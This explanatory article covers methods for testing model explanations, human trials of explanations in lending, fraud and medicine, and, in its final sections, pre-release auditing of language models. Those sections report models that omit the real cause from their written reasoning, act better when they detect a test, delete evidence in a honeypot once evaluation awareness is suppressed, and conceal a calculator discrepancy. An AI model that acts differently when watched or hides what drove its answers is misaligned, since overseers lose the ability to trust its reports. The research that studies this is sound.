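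Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of models with and without faults. Its subtitle is a direct reply to Adebayo's team, with the claim that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method for finding sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. Its developers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned to use four of them. The method clearly identified three of the four, reported the other, wind, as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Four shortcuts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the method didn't need to be told in advance which sounds to look for.

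Grouping did less well in an independent study. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on nine image data sets. In eight of them, at least one kind of picture that contradicted the shortcut was rare, with about ten examples among 1,000. SpRAy sorted the pictures almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness in simple artificial images, but it produced no usable groups in four of the nine data sets.

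SpRAy worked poorly even on a watermark when the watermark varied from faint to solid instead of being present or absent. Only 20 percent of the pictures that it put into one of the rare groups belonged there. On tissue slides, SpRAy separated out a few that had a black bar across them but missed the colour tint that distinguished the two hospitals. The bar may have been a second shortcut, but the researchers had no labels to check this. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they mostly drew the groups by hand, knowing what they hoped to find. They doubt that a tester without that knowledge could get the same results.

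### Finding hypotheses in the data

A hypothesis can also come from the training data instead of an explanation of the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts there and automates the whole loop for models that classify text. A language model reads examples and proposes suspicious patterns, each written as a small program that checks a sentence for the pattern. The software keeps the patterns that correlate with the same answer in two separate parts of the data.

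A pattern in the training data shows only that a shortcut is available. In one public collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is strongly associated with the answer "contradiction", but a classifier trained on those pairs may not use it. To test whether it does, one language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second checks the rewriting. If the classifier's confidence in the answer associated with the pattern drops, the classifier was using the pattern.

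BERT used nine of the ten patterns in the sentence pairs, while RoBERTa, a similar model, used only six. Checking the data alone would have produced the same warning for both models. On a different task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, the method found patterns in the data but no evidence that the classifier used them. As expected from this result, repairing the classifier for those patterns didn't help.

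The main patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava report, such as negation and words shared between the two sentences, were already well known. The training data of the language model that proposed them probably described them. The result is therefore better evidence that the experiments work than that the method can discover something new.

### Repair and retest

Rerunning the old test set isn't enough to check a repair, because a shortcut that worked there before will still work. For example, Delzer and Bender's model for detecting cancer in tissue slides was right on 99 percent of the validation images, where each hospital's colour tint was correlated with the diagnosis just as in training. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of every combination of tint and diagnosis, it was right on 55.3 percent of the images, and on 9.2 percent for the combination it handled worst.

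The repair that worked best in their study uses counterfactuals. Software makes a counterfactual of each picture, and an expert judges whether the right answer has changed along with the model's. If the model now classifies a healthy picture as cancer but only the tint has changed, developers add the altered picture to the training data with the label "healthy" and retrain the model. Delzer and Bender replaced the expert with a second model trained on balanced data.

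This raised accuracy on the balanced test from 55.3 to 78.7 percent, and on the worst combination from 9.2 to 45.9 percent. But with a different mix of the same kind of slides, balanced accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. The method had the best average on six of the nine data sets. Bender helped develop the method, so another team should repeat the comparison.

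A tester therefore needs to retest on new cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and to report the result for the worst group as well as the average. If the bank's supplier fixes the model using the 50 wrongly refused applicants, the tester should use applicants from other new estates, because the fix may work only for those 50. The old test set is still useful for checking whether the repair broke anything else.

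### Is interpretation a form of evaluation?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that understanding a model's mechanism can be a deeper kind of evaluation than scoring its outputs, provided that claims about the mechanism meet three conditions. A claim must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, holding across repeated runs and for inputs unlike the ones it came from. It must also be predictive, so that the tester can use it to predict how the model will behave in new cases.

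They illustrate the second condition with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine form. Suppose one unit inside the model is active whenever it does this, and that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The unit could represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or simply "male". The tester can't tell which from the training data, so they need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

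Lee's team rate four families of methods against the three conditions, and none meets them all. Attention weights, which record how much a language model draws on each word, fail all three. The highest-rated methods are mostly rated "maybe". The four families don't include heatmaps like those that revealed the source tags, but the shortcut studies allow a similar assessment of them.

The claim that the older classifier relied on source tags was falsifiable, and it correctly predicted how the classifier would label the Ferrari picture. The claim about the X-ray markers passed the same kind of test, with random patches as a control. Reproducibility is the weak point. SpRAy worked for its inventors but failed on many of Delzer and Bender's data sets, and the heatmaps in Adebayo's study highlighted a tag even for a model that did not rely on it. The false claim that this model relied on the tag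 was still falsifiable, because pasting the tag onto other pictures would have shown that it rarely changed the model's answers.

The evaluation comes mostly from the pasting, while the heatmap provides the idea for it, and a heatmap without a follow-up test shouldn't count as evaluation. But a confirmed claim about the mechanism supports conclusions that the individual tests don't. For example, a tester who knows that a classifier uses source tags can expect it to do badly on horses in a field, where there are no tags, before anyone collects such pictures. The tester couldn't predict this from a high accuracy score. The argument by Lee and colleagues therefore holds for claims that have survived a serious attempt to refute them, and so far those are mostly about simple, visible shortcuts.

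Explanation methods may help testers find faults and still not be worth using, because hypotheses can also come from domain experts, data checks or a language model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge such methods by the decisions they make possible and compare them with standard alternatives. (Barez and Isabelle Lee worked on both papers.) None of the shortcut studies compared sources of hypotheses. The bank could do so on a small scale by having the supplier plant several faults in copies of the loan model. Two teams of similar testers would get the same data, the same number of model runs and one day, but only one team would get the Shapley values. If both teams confirm the same number of faults, the bank can find such faults without the Shapley values.

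## Testing whether an explanation helps the people who use it

An explanation that helps a tester find faults may not help a loan officer who has ten minutes per application. To find out, the bank has to compare the decisions loan officers make with and without the explanation, on cases where it already knows the right answer.

Published research is unlikely to settle the question for the bank, because researchers seldom run such trials. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation with people.

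The true share is probably higher, because the team's search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of trial, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Nauta and colleagues reviewed a much smaller set of conference papers by hand and found studies with people in 22 percent of them. But many of the 128 studies the team found were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

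### Setting up the trial

The basic trial has the same three groups as the one described earlier for the mental health centre. Officers see the application alone, the application with the risk score, or the application with the score and the explanation. The group without the score provides a baseline for measuring how much the model itself helps. If a bank drops this group because it has already bought the model, it can't find out whether its officers do better without AI.

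If the bank has enough officers, it is worth adding a fourth arm with fake explanations, such as a chart showing another applicant's contributions. If officers do equally well with the fake chart, the real one helps only by making them slow down, and the bank can get that effect for less money.

The bank should assign officers to the arms at random and give them real past applications, their usual screen and their usual time limit. Officers who get the chart need a few practice cases first. Timing should start when the application appears, so that it includes the time spent reading the explanation.

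Each officer can also work in more than one arm. This takes fewer officers, because differences between people, such as how strict they are, largely cancel when each person is compared with themselves. However, people improve with practice, which favours whichever arm comes last. Half the officers should therefore start with the explanation and half without it, and no officer should see the same application twice.

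### When the score is right and when it is wrong

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong AI prediction and underreliance as rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy combines the two errors. To measure them separately, the bank can treat a score of 45 or less as a recommendation to lend and a higher score as a recommendation to refuse. It can then check each recommendation against the repayment records and count separately how often officers follow the right ones and the wrong ones.

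Suppose the recommendation is right for 800 of 1,000 applications:

| Arm | Right recommendations followed (of 800) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 200) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 680 | 120 | 760 |
| Score and explanation | 720 | 160 | 760 |

Officers are right 76 percent of the time with or without the explanation, but the explanation makes them follow the model more often, whether or not the model is right. They accept 80 percent of its mistakes with the explanation and 60 percent without it. If a recession then leaves the model right on only 600 of 1,000 applications, officers with the same habits will make 620 correct decisions with the explanation and 670 without it.

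*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment led from the US Army's research laboratory. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and three quarters also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

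None of the styles detectably changed accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in reliance seems to have come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The finding about wrong predictions is exploratory. The participants were members of the public. Timing started only after the explanation had finished appearing word by word, so the response times leave out much of the reading.

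A trial that includes only correct advice can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its trial used only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept any advice would have done very well in that trial.

An officer who agrees with the score may have reached the same decision without it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore compared people's estimates before and after they saw the model's, using a measure called weight of advice. If an officer puts an applicant's risk at 30 percent, sees a score of 70 and moves to 60, the officer has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the model, a weight of 0.75. The drawback is that giving a first estimate makes officers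 think about the case before they see the score, which may itself reduce overreliance.

### How many officers the bank needs

Suppose officers decide correctly 70 percent of the time with the score alone, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 75 percent. The number of decisions needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.70 and $p_2$ is 0.75. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions per arm.

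This formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same officer tend to be similar because some officers are more cautious than others. If the correlation between decisions by the same officer is $\rho$ and each officer makes $m$ decisions, the bank has to multiply the number of decisions it gives by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The trial then needs about 4,300 decisions, or 86 officers, per arm, and 258 officers for three arms.

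Collecting more decisions from each officer does little to reduce the number of officers needed. If each officer made 200 decisions instead of 50, the bank would still need about 69 officers per arm, and no number of decisions would bring that below 63. If every officer instead worked both with and without the explanation, making 25 decisions in each condition, the bank would need about 48 officers in total. This assumes that the explanation affects all officers in the same way.

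The requirement the bank wrote into its contract is far harder to test because it is about cost. Most decisions cost nothing and a few cost $5,000, so chance has a large effect on the average. In the earlier example, the explanation lowered the cost of mistakes from $150 to $140 per application, but the cost of a single decision has a standard deviation of about $700. Detecting that $10 saving would take roughly 72,000 independent decisions per arm, which would keep loan officers from their normal work for longer than any bank would allow.

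The bank could instead require a much larger saving, or set separate targets for the two kinds of mistake. It could also include more defaulted loans in the trial than officers normally see and adjust the results afterwards. The trial would then need fewer decisions, but the change in mix may affect how officers decide.

### Fraud analysts at Feedzai

Two studies with Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, show how much such choices may matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts accepted or declined real online purchases that the company's model was unsure about. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter,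 an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

The analysts judged 62 percent of purchases correctly with the data alone and 51 percent when they also saw the score. With explanations, their accuracy was between 57 and 60 percent. The score seemed to lower accuracy and the explanations seemed to restore part of it, but no explanation method differed significantly from the score alone. The team had planned the sample to detect differences of 15 points. Half the purchases in the trial were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts would see at work.

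*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the trial with the same three analysts, on purchases they hadn't seen before. This time, as in real use, 15 percent of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. The team also measured lost revenue, counting an approved fraud as three times the purchase price and a blocked honest purchase as 0.8 times the price.

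The experiment also included two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. Each arm had 500 purchases.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Correct decisions (%) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 9.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 51.3 |
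| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0 | 82.7 | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7 | 81.2 | 62.2 |

In the follow-up, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, reversing the first study's finding. Adding explanations to the score did not improve any measure of correct decisions or lost revenue. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

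The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm, but would have let through all the fraud. Analysts who used LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, though neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues can't say which of their changes reversed the result. Their trial is better but still small. The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the differences in speed. Even if the decisions were independent, a trial with 500 decisions per arm would probably miss an accuracy gain of less than about 7 points. The study therefore gives no reason to adopt these explanations for this job, but it doesn't prove that they have no effect. Its three analysts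 also can't represent the whole profession.

People may also ignore explanations once a trial is over. At Sandia National Laboratories, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues recorded how analysts used explanation tools in live cybersecurity work. The analysts didn't use the tools much, and the tools didn't improve the accuracy of their decisions.

### Ratings and guessing tasks

Satisfaction ratings would have misled Feedzai. In the follow-up, analysts were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, but their decisions were no better. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and rated them lower, but this didn't change their results either.

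Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a worse case. Participants had to match a document to the most suitable candidate, as a conference organiser matches papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made significantly worse decisions than participants who saw none.

Researchers also often ask participants to guess the model's output, which is convenient because the right answer is always available. But a loan officer can already see the model's score and has to decide whether to believe it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that guessing tasks don't measure whether people know when the model is likely to be wrong.

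Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a guessing task with a real decision. They showed people photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the guessing task, participants predicted the AI's answer, and they preferred and trusted the similar meals more. In the real task, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but were better at catching the AI's mistakes with the similar meals. A developer who chose the explanation that participants preferred in the real task would therefore have picked the one that made mistakes harder to catch.

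Users' ratings of explanations are sometimes informative. Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and those who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved. After measuring how explanations affect decisions, a bank could use such ratings to investigate who benefits.

### Cheap tests as a first filter

A bank with five candidate explanations can't afford a full trial of each. Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with cheap tests and moving on to expensive ones. Developers first take measurements that need no people, such as fidelity, then use simulated users, then people doing a simplified task, and finally real users doing the real task.

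*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduces simulated users, which are machine-learning models trained to predict the right answer from exactly what a participant would see. For the bank, a simulated loan officer receives the application, the score and the explanation, and predicts whether the borrower repaid. If it is no more accurate with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information beyond the application and score.

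Martin and Chen (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, ran this kind of simulation on the Feedzai task. None of the explanation methods beat the score alone, which matches the result with real analysts. The match is encouraging but weak evidence for the simulation, because one that never found a benefit would have produced the same result. A simulated officer also never gets tired or overlooks a line in the application, so the simulation could miss the benefit of an explanation that helps people just by directing their attention.

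Another inexpensive step is to estimate the most that any explanation could improve people's accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates this as the gap between people's accuracy when they have the AI's prediction and the accuracy possible with the best use of all the available information. It estimates the gap at roughly 10 and 15 percent in two earlier studies of text classification. If the bank's gap is smaller than its pass mark, no explanation can pass, and the bank can cancel the trial.

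These filters are justified when they use the same cases, information and question as the real job and the bank uses them only to drop weak candidates. A good result on a filter shouldn't count as evidence that the explanation helps officers.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let users catch a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. They read real cases of respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time.

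Every clinician then saw predictions from an AI model, and about half also saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
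| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

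The explanations for the model that relied on age revealed the problem by highlighting signs outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates. A tester who collects a hundred of these heatmaps may well notice that they keep highlighting bones, but a clinician with one patient has little reason to suspect that the model is estimating age. Testers should therefore find such biases before the model reaches a hospital.

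A false explanation can do harm even when the model is sound. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared insulin doses chosen by eight clinicians with those recommended by a panel of specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation, although the last improvement was not statistically significant. When the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations for ten cases, the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among junior doctors, who had gained the most from the real explanations.

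### Where explanations helped

The strongest positive result comes from a Siemens factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, had 48 workers each inspect 200 images of circuit boards. All saw a quality score from an AI model, and some also saw a heatmap of the areas the model flagged as possibly defective. Average accuracy, with good and defective boards weighted equally, was 88.6 percent with the score alone and 96.3 percent with the heatmap. The workers took about five seconds per image either way.

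The same team ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Accuracy rose from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but the reliance figures show that this gain came about differently:

| Group | Right predictions followed, score alone | With heatmap | Wrong predictions overruled, score alone | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% | 98.6% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
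| Radiologists | 72.4% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The radiologists followed the model more whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to better judgement of both right and wrong predictions, but only the factory results support that. Even there, the evidence on wrong predictions is thin, because the model must have been wrong about only five images in each experiment, judging by the reported error rates. A bank that wants to measure overreliance would need a trial with many more model mistakes.

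Results in medicine are mixed. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. It reports that explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. It reports that in one of these, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

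Averages can also hide the fact that some people do worse with an explanation. In the ultrasound study, clinicians were off by an average of 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 with the model's estimate, and 14.3 with both the estimate and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and some of the ten clinicians did worse with it. Nicolson and colleagues found no evidence that the clinicians' age, experience or prior opinions of AI predicted who would benefit.

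### What separates the cases

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the most convincing account of these differences. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones, and they reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Participants also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer paid more.

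This account fits the factory case well. A heatmap on a circuit board directs the worker to one spot, where they can see at a glance whether a component is missing, without knowing anything about the model. But a fraud analyst who learns which six inputs raised a score still has to work out whether the purchase is fraudulent, and a clinician who sees highlighted bones still has to diagnose the patient. Solving mazes is very different from hospital work, however, and nobody has tested this account by varying the effort of checking in a real job.

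If the model is better than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it will raise their accuracy, including a false explanation. That gain lasts only as long as the model stays better, so the bank should check the reliance figures even when accuracy has improved.

"Debt added 15 points" is useful to the loan officers if they can quickly check the debt. The bank could link each contribution to the document behind it, such as the debt statement or the dated postcode record, and test this version against the plain chart. Chen and Talwalkar report some support for designing around the task. In their matching experiment, highlighting the passages that two documents shared worked better than the score alone or the standard explanations, even though the highlights did not explain the model.

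## Explaining language models before release

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads an applicant's whole file and writes a recommendation. Shapley values worked well for three inputs but are much less help here, because the file has thousands of words, the output is a page of prose, and nobody can say what an employer's letter should look like for a reference applicant. Testers have two other sources of explanation. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester with white-box access can read the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally.

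Developers use both sources before they release a model. Unlike the simple loan model, a language model can often distinguish a test from real use, and it may behave better in the test. This evaluation awareness weakens any safety test that measures only behaviour.

### Reading the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is the easiest explanation to obtain, because it is already in plain language. Testers read a sample and have a second language model search the rest, for example for a plan to deceive the user or a remark that the situation looks like a test.

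But a model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and can leave out things that influenced the answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models can give fluent reasons that don't reflect what drove their answers.

To measure fidelity, a tester can add information that might sway the model and check whether its reasoning mentions it. The bank's tester could take 200 loan files that the model recommends refusing and add a note that the branch manager has already promised the loan. Some recommendations change from one run to the next, so the tester also runs each file twice without the note. Suppose the note changes 60 recommendations to "lend", and almost none change without it. The note then caused nearly all 60 changes. If the reasoning mentions the note in 15 of those cases, the model disclosed the cause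 about a quarter of the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a small case of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 background instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the company's public interface. The case shows that a model can leave out the cause of its answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

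Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured disclosure on a larger scale. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to give biased answers to medical questions, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. They trained only the final answers, not the reasoning. They then counted how often the reasoning behind a biased answer openly used the bias. The more often it did, the better an auditing language model could identify the bias just by questioning the biased model (rank correlation 0.79). The auditor's success varied a lot between biases and was highest for race and lowest for age.

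Written reasoning is therefore better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. A plan to cheat gives the tester a strong lead, but if nothing looks suspicious, the model may be sound or the cause of a fault may be missing from the text. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on testing published with the model, conceded that the company had no good way to decide when, and how far, to trust a monitor that reads reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a 2026 card, still lists reasoning that doesn't appear in the text as its first concern.

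### Probes, steering and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes an activation, a long list of numbers that it passes to the next layer.

A probe is a simple formula that checks activations for one kind of information. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, a tester records activations from tests and from ordinary conversations, then finds the direction in which the two groups differ. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) in tests and (1, 2) in conversations. The direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). To score an activation, the tester multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The test average scores 5 and the conversation average scores 0. A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks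 like one from a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies probes of this kind to six models that anyone can download, and uses another language model to judge whether their text also shows awareness of a test. But a probe can also learn a shortcut. If the tests are worded more formally than the conversations, the probe may be detecting formality.

Steering alters the activation while the model is running. Subtracting half the direction from (2.5, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5), which scores 1.5 and looks more like an activation from a conversation. The model continues from the altered activation, and the tester checks whether its behaviour changes. Steering therefore tests cause, as does pasting the source tag onto the picture of a Ferrari. Too large a change garbles the model's text. A change in any direction might disrupt its behaviour, so testers should also try random directions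 for comparison.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few of these directions, called "features", from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, one feature responded to false statements and invented terms, and made words such as "fraud" more likely in the output. Anthropic labelled it "fake or suspicious content". A language model writes most of these labels, and they can be wrong.

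### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences. It has two halves, which both start as copies of the model under test. The first half receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The second half sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first half for descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this as the fraction of variance explained:

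$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all activations. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The team's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score is a built-in measure of the fidelity of the description as a whole, so a description can score well and still contain false sentences. For example, the autoencoder's description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the passage,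 but they have no similar way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

Researchers can check whether a description of a model's activation has any connection to the model's behaviour by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

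The method takes a lot of computing. Training an autoencoder for a mid-sized open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after a preparatory stage. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so testers can't practically cover all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens and have to choose which parts to read.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

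The Sonnet 4.5 card describes a detailed early attempt to find out how much evaluation awareness matters. Anthropic gave the model "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company, has leaked the company's methods to students, and can delete the evidence without being seen. Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action in any of 100 honeypots, but in more than 80 percent of them it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

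Features related to fake content had also become more active on these scenarios during training. The testers therefore chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is being tested and one stating that it is having a conversation. The testers steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests.

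| Test | Responses mentioning a test | Harmful actions, normal | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed | Older model (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Steering away from ten random features produced no harmful actions, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. In the leak scenario, the normal model refused to delete the files, and its response did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

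Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness explains only part of the model's good behaviour. The research sabotage result supports this best, because a few percent is far below the older model's 40 percent. The honeypot result is weaker evidence, because with 100 prompts the new model's 9 percent is too close to the older model's 11 percent to tell them apart. In the worst case, then, the new model's advantage on this test disappeared. The testers also tuned the steering for the largest effect possible without garbling the text, so the 9 percent is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of behaviour in real use.

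It is also uncertain what the steering removed. The steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning somewhat. A steering direction might also combine evaluation awareness with something like ethical caution. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

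Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5 for deception, also couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness.

### From Opus 4.6 to the latest cards

Anthropic first used natural language autoencoders in a release audit for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. They were most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions showed "Russian" long before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. The auditors guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it.

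In another case, auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the auditors concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also found the early answer.

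In the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses showed awareness by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned a test. The rate changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and it tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

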